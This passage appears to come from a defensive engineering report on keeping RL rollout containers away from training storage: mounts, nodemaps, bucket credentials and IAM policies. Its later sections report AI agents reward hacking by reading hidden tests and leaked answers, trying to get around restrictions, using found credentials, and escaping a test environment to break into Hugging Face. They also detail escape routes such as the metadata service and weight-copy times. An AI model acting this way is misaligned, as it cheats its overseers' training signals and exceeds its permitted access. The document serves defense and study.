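A process that claims to be user 2001 becomes user 102001 on the filesystem, so it has no ownership rights to the trainer's files. Root is squashed because `admin` is 0 by default. The clients can mount the primary fileset, `scratch`, and an alternate, `data`, but not `ckpt`, `rewards` or `tests`. The engineers must assign ownership of each `scratch` folder to the shifted ID, so user 20001's folder belongs to 120001. They must also activate nodemaps with a separate command. Activation affects all clients at once, so the training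 nodes need a suitable nodemap first.

The `--ro` flag in the last line forces clients to mount `data` read-only. Lustre 2.17 introduced read-only filesets and the ability to have more than one fileset in a nodemap. Lustre's website listed 2.17.0, released on December 29, 2025, as the current major release in July 2026. The nodemap property `readonly_mount` can also make all access read-only for a group of clients, overriding the settings of individual filesets. Sites on the older 2.15 series do not have read-only filesets and would need to check whether their version supports `readonly_mount`.

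All of this depends on the NID, and someone with root access on one machine can try to use another machine's address. *Changing nodemap membership paradigms* (Buisson, 2025) gives two grounds for relying on NIDs: users have no root access on the clients, or the clients authenticate with Kerberos or a shared key. With a shared key, the server looks up the key for the nodemap that matches the client's NID and uses it to check a code the client computed with its own copy. A rollout node that takes a training node's address fails this check unless it also has the training nodes' key.

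A shared key authenticates the machine, not the user, as HPCwire (2016) reported while the feature was in development. With Kerberos, each client machine has its own identity, and users need separate ones (Buisson, 2019). The Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption* says a key works only from the addresses in its nodemap, so someone who steals a key also needs one of those addresses. Buisson has since proposed identifying clients by the key alone. Administrators could then move machines between groups without updating address lists, but a stolen key would work from any machine that can reach the servers and whose address isn't banned.

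Nodemaps distinguish machines but normally can't distinguish containers on the same machine, because those containers share the Lustre client in its kernel. The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) distinguishes clusters that give each tenant its own nodes from clusters where containers of different tenants share nodes. Nodemaps work much better when each tenant has its own nodes. If a trainer and a rollout share a node, a nodemap that lets the trainer write checkpoints gives the same permission to the node's other containers, and only their mounts and user IDs keep them from using it. NFS exports have the same limitation.

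### Reaching a file server without a mount

A rollout container that mounts nothing may still be able to contact the file server over the network. An NFS client is a program that sends RPCs and doesn't have to be part of the kernel, so model-written code could use an ordinary NFS library to send requests without permission to mount anything.

The server would then decide by network address. Many clusters send a container's traffic out under its node's address, so the server may be unable to distinguish the container's requests from those of the node's kernel. If containers have their own addresses, a broad rule such as `10.20.0.0/16` may include them. Requiring a port below 1024 gives limited protection, since root in a container can often use those ports. If the server accepts the connection under AUTH_SYS, the code can choose its user ID, and root squash again affects only ID 0.

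Kerberos would stop code that has no ticket, and mutual TLS would stop code that has no certificate or key. Both matter more when a container accesses the server directly than when it uses a mounted directory, because the node's kernel doesn't supply its own credentials for direct access. Lustre's standard client is part of the kernel, and a container can't normally load one, which makes direct access harder. A site with untrusted code should still require keys rather than rely on the code lacking a suitable client.

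Code that can reach the server's ports can also exploit faults in the server software before file permissions apply. Myklebust and Lever describe decoding untrusted messages as a common source of vulnerabilities. According to Lever's summary for Linux 7.1, generated code replaced handwritten decoding code in the server's file-locking service, partly to improve memory safety.

For these reasons, rollout containers should have no network route to the file servers. Firewall rules like those of Yan and colleagues block that route without breaking the containers' mounts. The file servers' own rules are still necessary, because code that escapes from a container to the node can use the node's network.

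### Access to the run under each setting

The table applies these settings to the same checkpoint and to the run's reward log. The log belongs to the grader's user, 2002, but has mode 666, so everyone may write to it. The engineers chose this mode because the controller and the grader run as different users and setting up a shared group would have taken longer. Everyone may enter both directories.

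The container mounts the whole run read-write and has no user namespace. User 1001 belongs to none of the relevant groups and can't become root. "Both" means the process can read the checkpoint and write to the reward log.

| NFS setting | Similar Lustre setting | Root as user 0 | Root after switching to user 2001 | User 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rw,no_root_squash` | Nodemaps inactive, no root squash | Both | Both | Write rewards |
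| `rw,root_squash` | `admin=0`, `trusted=1` | Write rewards | Both | Write rewards |
| `rw,root_squash` with mutual TLS | The same, with a shared key | Write rewards | Both | Write rewards |
| `ro,root_squash` | The same, with a read-only fileset | Neither | Read checkpoint | Neither |
| `rw,all_squash` | `admin=0`, `trusted=0`, no ID mappings | Write rewards | Write rewards | Write rewards |
| `ro,all_squash` | The same, with a read-only fileset | Neither | Neither | Neither |
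| `rw,sec=krb5`, no user tickets on the node | Not shown | Write rewards | Neither | Neither |
| Separate filesystem that holds only `scratch` | Fileset for `scratch` only | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Mutual TLS does not change these results because the container uses an approved node's connection. In the Kerberos row, user 0 can write to the log because a Linux client normally uses the machine's Kerberos identity for root. The row assumes that the server treats this identity as an unprivileged user. If the trainer's ticket were on the node, the process that switches to user 2001 might be able to access both files.

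Most of the remaining write access comes from the reward log's mode. Changing the mode to 660 and assigning the log to a group for the controller and the grader would prevent user 1001 and any squashed user from writing to it. A process that can switch to user 2002 under AUTH_SYS could still do so.

### Why sites keep weaker settings

The strongest settings in the table are not technically difficult to apply to storage that only rollouts use. They are harder to apply to a filesystem that trainers, graders and people share, because a trainer can't save checkpoints through a read-only export, and squashing every user removes the file ownership that other users rely on.

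Kerberos adds administrative work. Myklebust and Lever explain that every client needs its own key material, even short-lived ones, and that a site normally has to manage machine and user identities together. A cloud provider may want to manage the machines and leave the users to its customers. Rollouts that mount storage through the node need one machine key per node rather than per container, but a cluster that adds and removes nodes all day still has to distribute and revoke those keys automatically. Training jobs that run for weeks also need a way to renew their tickets without a person present.

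Encryption also reduces performance. Kerberos encrypts each NFS message with a key that depends on the user, so moving encryption to special hardware is impractical on systems with many users. Hardware support is more likely for TLS because other network protocols already use it widely. Myklebust and Lever give no benchmarks for either method, and the effect on a training run would depend on how much data it reads and how busy its processors are. A team would have to measure the effect with its own checkpoints and datasets.

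On Lustre, administrators must keep nodemaps' address ranges from overlapping and update them when machines change groups. New rules take tens of seconds to reach all servers, which is slow for rollouts that last a few minutes. Lustre 2.17 has temporary nodemaps for such short jobs. They exist only in the servers' memory and can further restrict an existing nodemap, but the site needs its own software to create them on every server.

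Many sites can't use these features yet. In April, Jones (2026) presented a survey of 47 respondents in *Community Release Update*. More than half used Lustre for AI or machine learning, and 2.15 was clearly the most common release series. Asked which release they would adopt next for long-term use, 47 percent chose 2.17 and 53 percent chose 2.18, which the developers planned to release in the fourth quarter of 2026.

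## How bucket mounts turn credentials into file access

Suppose the engineers replace their file server with Amazon S3, the object store of Amazon Web Services (AWS). They create a bucket called `lab-runs` and mount it at `/shared`, so the checkpoint keeps its old path, `/shared/run42/ckpt/step_400.pt`. An NFS server decides access by comparing a user ID with the file's owner and mode, but S3 never receives the user ID and instead checks the credential behind each request.

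### Reading a file through Mountpoint

AWS's software for these mounts is Mountpoint for Amazon S3. It relies on FUSE (Filesystem in Userspace), a Linux feature that passes file operations to an ordinary program. Suppose a command in a rollout container reads `/shared/run42/data/task-0917/dates.csv`:

1. The kernel passes the request to Mountpoint, which removes the mount path and is left with the object's name in the bucket, called its key, `run42/data/task-0917/dates.csv`.
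2. Mountpoint looks for a credential. According to AWS's *Configuring Mountpoint for Amazon S3*, it searches the same places as AWS's command-line tool, including environment variables, files in the user's home directory and the role attached to the machine. A role is an identity with its own permissions, and AWS issues temporary keys to programs that use it.
3. Mountpoint signs its requests with those keys. It sends two at once to find out whether the name belongs to a file or a directory, then fetches the contents with a `GetObject` request for a range of bytes.
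4. S3 identifies the role from the signature and checks the policies attached to the role and the bucket. If they allow `s3:GetObject` for this key, S3 returns the data and the kernel gives it to the command.

If Mountpoint runs with the trainer's role, S3 treats every request as the trainer's, whichever container the file operation came from.

### Writing a file through Cloud Storage FUSE

Google's equivalent, Cloud Storage FUSE, follows similar steps. Google Cloud lists four requests for a command that copies a file into the mount. The first two look up the name, first as a file and then as a directory. The third creates an empty object, and the fourth uploads the contents when the program closes the file. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage FUSE CLI reference* also describes streaming writes, now the default, which upload the data while the program is still writing.

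Cloud Storage FUSE finds its credential through Application Default Credentials, which can fall back to the service account attached to the machine. Google's storage service then checks whether that account has permission to create the object.

If a program changes one byte in the middle of a checkpoint, Cloud Storage FUSE uploads the entire file again. By default, Mountpoint lets programs create new files but does not allow them to overwrite or delete existing ones. An administrator can allow these operations with `--allow-overwrite` and `--allow-delete`.

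Mountpoint's default setting prevents accidental overwrites, but the role it uses may still have permission to make them. The permission to create an S3 object, `s3:PutObject`, normally also covers replacing one, so a program with the role's keys can replace a checkpoint by sending its own request to S3. On Google Cloud, replacing an object also requires permission to delete it, so an account that may only create objects can add results without being able to overwrite earlier ones.

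### File modes, prefixes and read-only mounts

On a Mountpoint mount, the mount command determines the owner and mode that `ls -l` shows. By default, all files appear to belong to the user who ran the command, and options such as `--uid` and `--file-mode` change what appears for every file. FUSE also blocks other local users, even root, unless the command includes `--allow-other` or `--allow-root`. These settings can separate users on one machine, but they do not affect other machines that mount the same bucket. AWS notes that permissions in IAM, its access-management system, always apply as well. Google Cloud says that "POSIX-style access control does not work" on its mounts.

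S3 Files, a newer AWS service, does keep file ownership and modes, which it stores as metadata on the S3 objects (AWS, *Understanding how synchronization works*). The bucket's policies, not that metadata, still control access for programs that send requests straight to the bucket.

Both clients can mount part of a bucket. With `--prefix run42/data/task-0917/`, Mountpoint shows only objects whose keys begin with that prefix. Google Cloud's *Mount Cloud Storage buckets by using Cloud Storage FUSE* documents `--only-dir` for the same purpose and `-o ro` for a read-only mount. Without `--only-dir`, the mount contains the entire bucket.

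A command that can use only the mount can't get past these options, because the client adds the prefix to every path and rejects writes. But the storage service doesn't enforce them, so if model-written code obtains the client's credential and has a network route to the service, it can use an ordinary S3 library to request any key that the role's policy allows.

### Credentials of the node, the driver and the pod

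On Kubernetes, a storage driver usually starts Mountpoint and attaches the bucket to the pod. AWS's driver follows the Container Storage Interface (CSI), a standard for storage drivers. AWS's *Configuring the Mountpoint for Amazon S3 CSI Driver* describes three possible sources of the credential.

The simplest source of credentials is the node. An administrator attaches a role to the virtual machine, and Mountpoint obtains and renews the keys automatically. Any other program that can request keys from the machine's metadata service gets the same role. If trainers and rollouts run on nodes of the same type, that role has to include write access to the checkpoints.

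The administrator can instead give the driver its own role, which the whole cluster uses by default. The keys stay with the driver's components, so code inside a rollout container has only the mount, and the prefix option does limit what it can reach. But the driver's role must cover everything that any pod mounts, so if an engineer forgets the prefix in one volume, that pod can access whatever the role allows in the bucket.

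The credential can also belong to the pod. AWS's *Mountpoint for Amazon S3 CSI driver introduces new access controls* announced this option in October 2024. Until then, the driver used one administrator-configured role for every pod. With `authenticationSource: pod` in the volume's settings, S3 can apply different policies to a trainer and a rollout even if they share a node.

When a mount uses pod credentials, EKS (AWS's Kubernetes service) gives the pod's containers a token that they can exchange for the pod role's keys. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` doesn't remove this token because EKS adds it separately. Engineers should therefore assume that model-written code can bypass the mount's options by using the role directly. Pod credentials are still the best choice on a cluster that runs both trainers and rollouts, provided the role's policy allows only what the rollout should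 be able to do. On a cluster reserved for rollouts, a driver role that covers only tasks and results would also work.

### The metadata service

A cloud virtual machine can request information about itself, including temporary keys for its role, from a metadata service at 169.254.169.254. The service identifies the machine but not which program or container sent the request. A rollout container may therefore be able to get the machine's keys even if it has no mount and no credential of its own.

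Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a tutorial on running model-written code during training, lists this theft of the node's tokens among the main risks. The tutorial runs the code in gVisor, which doesn't prevent the theft because the request is ordinary network traffic, so it adds a network policy that allows all outgoing traffic except to the metadata address. The policy applies to pods with a particular label, but the tutorial's pod template uses that label only to choose nodes, so the policy may not apply to the pods it creates. A team that copies the example should check from inside a sandbox that the address is unreachable. Yan and colleagues' stricter firewall rules would also block that address.

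On AWS, a setting called the hop limit can keep containers from reaching the instance metadata service. In the newer version of the service, a program must first request a session token, and the hop limit sets how many network steps the reply can cross. A limit of 1 normally keeps the reply from reaching a container with its own network. However, the S3 driver needs a limit of at least 2 to detect its region automatically when it uses certain pod credentials, and raising the limit may also open the service to every rollout on the node. Administrators can avoid raising it by naming the region in the volume's `stsRegion` setting. They must also turn off the older version of the service, because it requires no session token and the hop limit therefore doesn't block access to it.

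Network rules can fail, so the rollout nodes' own role should have no access to the training bucket. An attacker who stole the nodes' keys then couldn't use them to read or change the run's files.

### Separate roles for the trainer and the rollout

This policy gives the trainer's role read and write access to `ckpt` and read access to `rewards`:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
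    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-runs",
      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "s3:prefix":
        ["run42/ckpt/*", "run42/rewards/*"] } } },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject",
                 "s3:AbortMultipartUpload"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-runs/run42/ckpt/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
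      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-runs/run42/rewards/*" }
  ]
}
```

Listing is an operation on the bucket, so it needs its own policy statement with a condition that limits it to the prefix. The trainer can't delete anything, so a separate job would have to remove old checkpoints.

The rollout may read one task and upload one result:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
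  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-runs",
      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "s3:prefix":
        "run42/data/task-0917/*" } } },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-runs/run42/data/task-0917/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource":
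        "arn:aws:s3:::lab-runs/run42/scratch/rollout-88213/result.tar" }
  ]
}
```

The slash before each asterisk matters. The pattern `task-0917*` would also match a folder called `task-09170`.

Now suppose the engineers give all trainers and rollouts one role with their combined permissions. They mount only `task-0917` in the rollout container, as read-only. If the code in the container gets the role's keys, it can still download the checkpoints, read the reward log and replace `step_400.pt`. S3 allows this because the role must permit the same kinds of request from the trainer. If the grader uses the role too, the code can also read the hidden tests. A quick test of the mount won't reveal this access, because it finds no checkpoints and can't write. If the engineers notice the problem and withdraw the role's permissions, they also stop the trainer.

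The bucket's own policy can guard against such mistakes by denying writes to `ckpt` from every role except the trainer's. The denial holds even if someone later gives a rollout role too much access.

Engineers can avoid writing a new policy for every rollout by using a variable in place of the folder name. AWS's *Mountpoint for Amazon S3 CSI driver v2* shows a policy in which AWS replaces the variable with the pod's Kubernetes namespace. The name of the pod's service account also works. The engineers could create a service account called `task-0917` for that task's rollouts, and one policy would then give every such account its own folder in `data`. Rollouts of the same task can safely share read access to its inputs, but their results still need separate write permissions.

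### Cached copies

Caches complicate this separation because they hold copies of objects outside the bucket. Version 2 of AWS's driver can run one Mountpoint process for several pods on a node if they have the same settings, including namespace, service account and credential source. These pods can also share a local cache. In AWS's demonstration, one pod took 0.22 seconds to count the words in a 2.4-megabyte file, and a second pod on the same node took 0.09 seconds.

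If each task has its own service account, only rollouts of the same task would share a process. They could already read the same inputs, so the cache gives them no new access while their isolation holds. But according to AWS's *Configuring and using Mountpoint*, the local cache's contents are unencrypted, so code that escapes to the node can read them without an S3 credential if it has enough local permissions. If a grader's pod uses a cache on the same node, that cache may contain the grader's hidden tests.

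Mountpoint can also keep a cache in a second bucket that many machines share. It copies objects of up to one megabyte there, and anyone with access to the second bucket can read the copies, even if the original bucket's policy denies them access. Checkpoints are too large for this cache, but hidden tests and reference answers often fit, so graders and rollouts should not share one. Mountpoint never deletes the copies, so an administrator has to set an expiry rule.

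### Signed URLs and the 2023 Microsoft exposure

A signed URL lets anyone who has it perform a particular operation on stored data until it expires. For the example rollout, the controller could sign one URL for downloading the task's inputs as a single archive and another for uploading `result.tar`. The container would then not need a role or a bucket mount, but it would need a network route to the storage service. Code in the container can reuse the URLs until they expire, so the grader should make its own copy of the result before scoring it.

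How well this works depends on what the URL permits. In June 2023, the security company Wiz found a URL in a public code repository from Microsoft's AI research division. It was there so that readers could download image-recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The URL contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, Azure's form of signed access. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token gave "full control" permissions over the entire storage account. Anyone with the link could list, read, overwrite and delete files, including the models.

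The account held 38 terabytes of private data besides the models. This included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Someone first put a token in the repository in July 2020, and in October 2021 its expiry date was changed to October 2051. The storage account itself was private, so an administrator checking its settings would have seen nothing wrong.

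Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the token was too permissive and that Wiz had used it to access the internal data. Microsoft found no exposed customer data and no risk to other internal services. Its scanner had detected the URL earlier, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz's report. Neither account describes anyone altering a model, but Wiz points out that an attacker could have done so, and that files in the models' format can execute code when loaded.

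This case shows how a credential meant for downloading a few models can give write access to every model in the account, although a person published the link and no rollout or mount was involved. Microsoft now advises customers to limit each URL to the smallest resource and the fewest operations needed, and to have it expire within an hour. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for shared files, which would have protected the backups even if the token had the same mistake.

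An administrator can't individually revoke an account-wide SAS token, the type in this case, because Azure has no record of it to delete. The administrator has to replace the key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key. Azure lets administrators tie narrower tokens to a stored access policy and revoke them by changing that policy.

### Versioning, object lock and conditional writes

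Role policies and signed URLs can protect both secrecy and integrity, because they can restrict reading and writing. Storage services also offer three features that help only with integrity:

| Feature | Effect on a checkpoint | Effect on secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Keeps the old contents when someone replaces or deletes it | None, and old versions of a secret file remain in the bucket |
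| Object lock | Prevents deletion of a stored version until a set date | None |
| Conditional write | Rejects an upload if the object already exists or has changed | None |

Versioning and object lock on S3 don't stop someone with write permission from uploading a new object under the same name. S3 keeps the original `step_400.pt`, but an inference server that requests the file by name gets the newest version. To benefit from the lock, the server has to request the file using the version ID that the trainer recorded when it saved the checkpoint. Engineers must keep that record where rollouts can't change it.

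Conditional writes work well against accidental overwrites. When two Cloud Storage FUSE mounts write to the same object at once, the first to finish succeeds and the other gets an error. Code that sends its own requests can omit the condition, so the condition protects against deliberate replacement only if the bucket's policy requires it. S3 supports such a policy, which lets a trainer publish each checkpoint once under a name that nobody can reuse while the object exists.

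Some of these features don't work well with mounts. Google Cloud doesn't formally support Cloud Storage FUSE on buckets with versioning and warns of unpredictable behaviour. A bucket with a retention policy, which prevents objects from being deleted or replaced for a set period, must be mounted read-only, and every write through the mount fails. A trainer on Google Cloud would have to upload its protected checkpoints through the storage API instead. S3 Files, by contrast, requires versioning, according to AWS's *Prerequisites for S3 Files*, so when a program overwrites a checkpoint through that filesystem, the bucket keeps the earlier contents as an older version.

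## What read access exposes

On the hypothetical cluster, every rollout container can read all of `/shared/run42`, and the harm depends on the directory. The hidden tests and reference answers in `tests` are the most useful files to a model trying to earn a reward. The logs and trajectories in `rewards` may contain the same answers. Configuration files may hold credentials for other systems. The checkpoints in `ckpt` are little help with any task, but they contain the model itself, which an outsider might want to steal.

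The published evidence on what read access exposes is strongest for answers. Developers and researchers have repeatedly found models reading solutions left accessible to them. Most of these solutions were in the container's own files or on the internet, so the cases don't show how often a storage mount exposes answers. Read access alone can be enough for a model to recover a known fix. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, calls this solution leakage and distinguishes it from verifier exploitation, in which the model changes or bypasses the tests.

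### Hidden tests and reference answers

Suppose the model repairing the date program opens its task's folder in `tests`. The test script lists the inputs the grader will try and the outputs it expects. The model can write a program that returns those outputs without fixing the date error. If the folder also holds the reference answer, the model can copy it. Either way, the attempt earns a reward of 1.

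*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a study from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that obtained hidden test files and wrote the expected error text straight into its solution. Jain also had a second model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs that developers have since fixed. In 63 percent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix. It usually found the fix on the public web, but in 9 percent of all attempts it searched the project's version history.

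Version history resembles an overly broad mount because commands in the container can read it without a network. The task gives the model a project as it stood before the fix, but the container image often includes the later history. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave an open model 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro with access to the history and the network. The model took at least one shortcut in 19 attempts: it found the fix in the history in 17, read the reference tests in 13, and fetched source code over the network in 7. It solved 39 tasks with this access and 30 without it. The gain of nine is smaller than the 19 attempts with shortcuts, which suggests that the model could have solved about half of those tasks without a shortcut.

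Explicitly forbidding agents in the prompt to retrieve the reference solution doesn't reliably prevent it. *AuraForge* (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and agent software with such a prompt, and the agents still retrieved the solution in 16 percent of 5,174 runs, and in up to 40 percent of one model's runs.

Measured rates vary widely with the set-up. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Pro by 6.87 points. Jain's stricter set-up, which also restricted the network, lowered the same model's score by less than one point. Jain notes that the prompt affects how often agents try to read the answer, so a low rate under one prompt is weak evidence that leaving the answer readable is harmless.

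Answers can also be left in files by accident. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the task environments on the same platform that later runs the rollouts. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses separate accounts for the two stages and removes leftover data before packing an environment, so that reference answers don't end up in the image.

Cursor had this problem with tasks that asked the model to rewrite a feature deleted from a working project. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes two tasks in which the model used leftover files that a search for the deleted source file would have missed. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a type-checking cache. In the other, it reconstructed a programming interface from compiled Java code.

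*CodeMidas* (2026), a system that creates training tasks from existing code, removes compiled files and caches and then has an agent search the whole environment for anything that still gives the solution away. Such a search can catch gaps in the clean-up rules like the one described in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), where the image-building code removed later commit history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After the researchers fixed this, none of the eight models they compared scored higher than before, and one lost 8 points.

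A build cache on shared storage needs as much protection as the answers. If the people or agents who prepare tasks use the same cache as the rollouts, it may contain a compiled copy of the reference solution, even if no rollout container mounts `tests`.

### Platform logs, reward logs and grader text

In production, Huang and colleagues observed DeepSeek's agents looking for leftover answers in platform-managed files and communication channels, including the logs of the program that executes their commands. DeepSeek has since restricted access to these files. One agent's failed attempt to get around the restriction corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down. Huang and colleagues don't report how often agents looked for answers this way. They conclude that checking only the final output can't reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended.

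The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw similar attempts in cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string in a simulated network. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some runs, and that one common method was to probe the evaluation software for a leaked solution. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (The Decoder, 2026) gives GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1 percent. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts. These runs were evaluations, so the models were not trained on rewards from them.

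It is less clear whether more capable models do this more often. AISI found no clear trend across developers. Jain found a steep rise between two versions of Claude Opus but not among GPT models. Liu and colleagues report that a smaller model used the shortcuts much less than their 27-billion-parameter model.

A reward log may help a rollout because its scores show which stored attempts passed, and the grader's text may show what output the tests require. If an earlier attempt at the date task failed, the log could contain "expected 2024-03-04, got 2024-04-03". That line gives the correct output for one input, and the logs of several failed attempts may reveal most of the test. If the grader is a language model, its written reasons can show which features of an answer it rewards, and the model being trained could then add those features without improving the work.

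### Trajectories and datasets

*KnitTrans* (2026), which is about how completed rollouts reach the trainer, uses "sample" to mean a prompt and its group of trajectories. If rollouts can read the directory where the trajectories are stored, each rollout may find other attempts at its own task.

The records can be very complete. In the training framework *AgentTune* (2026), a rollout's output includes every step with its tool calls, the final response and the reward. For evaluation, *Planner-R1* (2025) saves trajectories as JSONL, a text format with one record per line that ordinary commands can search. A rollout on the hypothetical cluster could look up its own task in `rewards`, find an attempt that earned a reward of 1, and copy the solution. It could also copy another attempt's repaired program from `scratch`.

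Attempts in one group run at about the same time, so only the slower ones could copy from the faster. Older records are more useful to copy from because training often returns to the same tasks. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained on a pool of 160 tasks for more than 200 passes. If the trajectories stay readable throughout such a run, the model can copy successful attempts from earlier passes.

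Copying also distorts the comparison of rewards within a group. Suppose one of eight attempts solves the task by itself and the other seven copy it. All eight get a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the original gets no credit. If only three attempts copy it and four fail, the three copies get the same positive advantage as the original. This harm is possible, but none of these works reports a rollout that copied a stored trajectory.

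Read access to datasets matters most when the answers are stored with the questions. Each GSM8K problem comes with a worked answer, so a rollout that could read the data directory in CoreWeave's tutorial could look up answers during both training and validation. The validation score would then rise without the model getting better at mathematics, and the team might keep the wrong checkpoint.

Reading a dataset can also put its contents into the model. Trainers usually exclude tool output from the weight update, and AgentTune records which tokens came from the environment. But if the model repeats a test answer or a customer's personal details in its own text, the trainer normally includes that text in the update. A copy also remains in the trajectory, which more people may be able to read than the original dataset.

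### Why training reinforces a leak

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs to look for the origins of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to the original library and compare the outputs with those of its own version.

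A flaw in the set-up let the agent write files into the environment that held the reference library, which gave it direct access to the program. The agent needed write access only to reach the reference answer, which it then read and copied exactly. It received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. On the hypothetical cluster, rollout containers already mount the reference answers, so a model could do the same without exploiting a flaw.

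OpenAI found that this kind of cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The vast majority of cases involved answers on public websites or in version history.

The formula for the advantage explains the rise. Suppose eight rollouts attempt a hard task, one finds the reference answer and earns 1, and the other seven fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is

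s = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331.

The rollout that found the answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about 2.65. Each of the others has −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. An honest solution would have received the same 2.65, because the formula uses only the rewards. The trainer usually applies the advantage to all the text the model generated in that rollout, including the command that opened the answer file, so the model becomes more likely to run that command, possibly on other tasks too.

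The table shows how the advantages change as more of the group finds the answer, assuming that nobody solves the task honestly.

| Rollouts that find the answer | Mean reward | Advantage of each that finds it | Advantage of each that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | none fail |

An attempt that succeeds by using leaked data gets the largest positive advantage when few others in its group succeed. Once most of the group uses the leak, an attempt that fails without it gets a large negative advantage, so training discourages the model from solving that task legitimately. This effect ends only when every attempt succeeds, and by then the model has learned to use the leak.

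The effect doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation, a step Liu and colleagues left out of one of their training recipes. Without the division, the same group of eight would have advantages of 0.875 and −0.125, with the same signs as before.

Liu and colleagues also trained a nine-billion-parameter model in containers that still held the projects' later history. The share of rollouts that ran a command to look beyond the current version of the code rose from about 5 percent at step 10 to 99 percent by step 200. This behaviour raised the mean reward by 0.30, where a passing solution earns 1. The team now removes the history, but the removal can fail without stopping the run. On an earlier run, the researchers noticed only after 240 steps that the history had not been removed.

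A team can correct an inflated evaluation score by closing the leak and repeating the test, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to retrieve answers needs retraining.

Choosing tasks by success rate may not remove those with leaked answers. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which trains a model to operate computers, gives each candidate task eight trial rollouts and keeps it only if some succeed and some fail. This drops tasks that no trial solves, where a leak would be the only way to earn a reward. But if one trial succeeds by finding the leaked answer and the others fail, the task enters training with its leak.

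### Credentials in configuration files

Training configurations sometimes contain passwords or access keys, such as those for a storage bucket or an experiment-tracking service. On the hypothetical cluster, the run configuration is in `ckpt`. If it contains the trainer's key for a bucket, a rollout that reads the file and can reach the bucket over the network gains the trainer's permissions on that bucket, even if the rollout's own mount is read-only.

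OpenAI's report shows that agents use credentials they find. During the July incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and shared them with other agents through a message board the agents had improvised in a package repository. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of the repository's storage, and used it to regain administrator access to the repository. These were evaluation runs, and the credentials were not in training configurations, but the incident shows that a secret in shared storage can outlast the run that left it and be useful to a different model.

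### Checkpoints

A checkpoint gives a rollout little help with its current task, because ordinary commands can't search the weights for the reference answer and most rollout containers lack the GPUs to run a large model. A person who controls code in the container, perhaps through a malicious package that a task installs, would have a clearer motive to copy the weights, since they could sell them or run the model without the developer's safeguards. As of October 2026, no public report describes a rollout reading or copying a checkpoint through a storage mount.

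The size of the weights limits how quickly anyone can copy them. Cursor's account of training Composer 2.5 mentions a one-trillion-parameter model, whose weights would occupy 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The optimizer state can make a full checkpoint several times larger, but a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need it. Someone who can process the weights before sending them could also reduce them to four bits each, or 0.5 terabytes in total, though this usually lowers the model's quality.

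The copy time is the number of bits divided by the transfer rate, assuming a constant rate and no overhead. The fastest rate in the table is that of one DeepSeek storage server, which has two 400-gigabit-per-second network connections, according to Huang and colleagues.

| Transfer rate | 2 TB (two bytes per parameter) | 0.5 TB (four bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
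| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

The upper rows describe connections inside a cluster. A single container would rarely get a storage server's full bandwidth, since many containers share each machine. The lower rows are closer to what a limited connection out of the cluster might allow. Smaller models take far less time to transfer. An eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter occupies 16 gigabytes, which would take about 3.6 hours even at 10 megabits per second.

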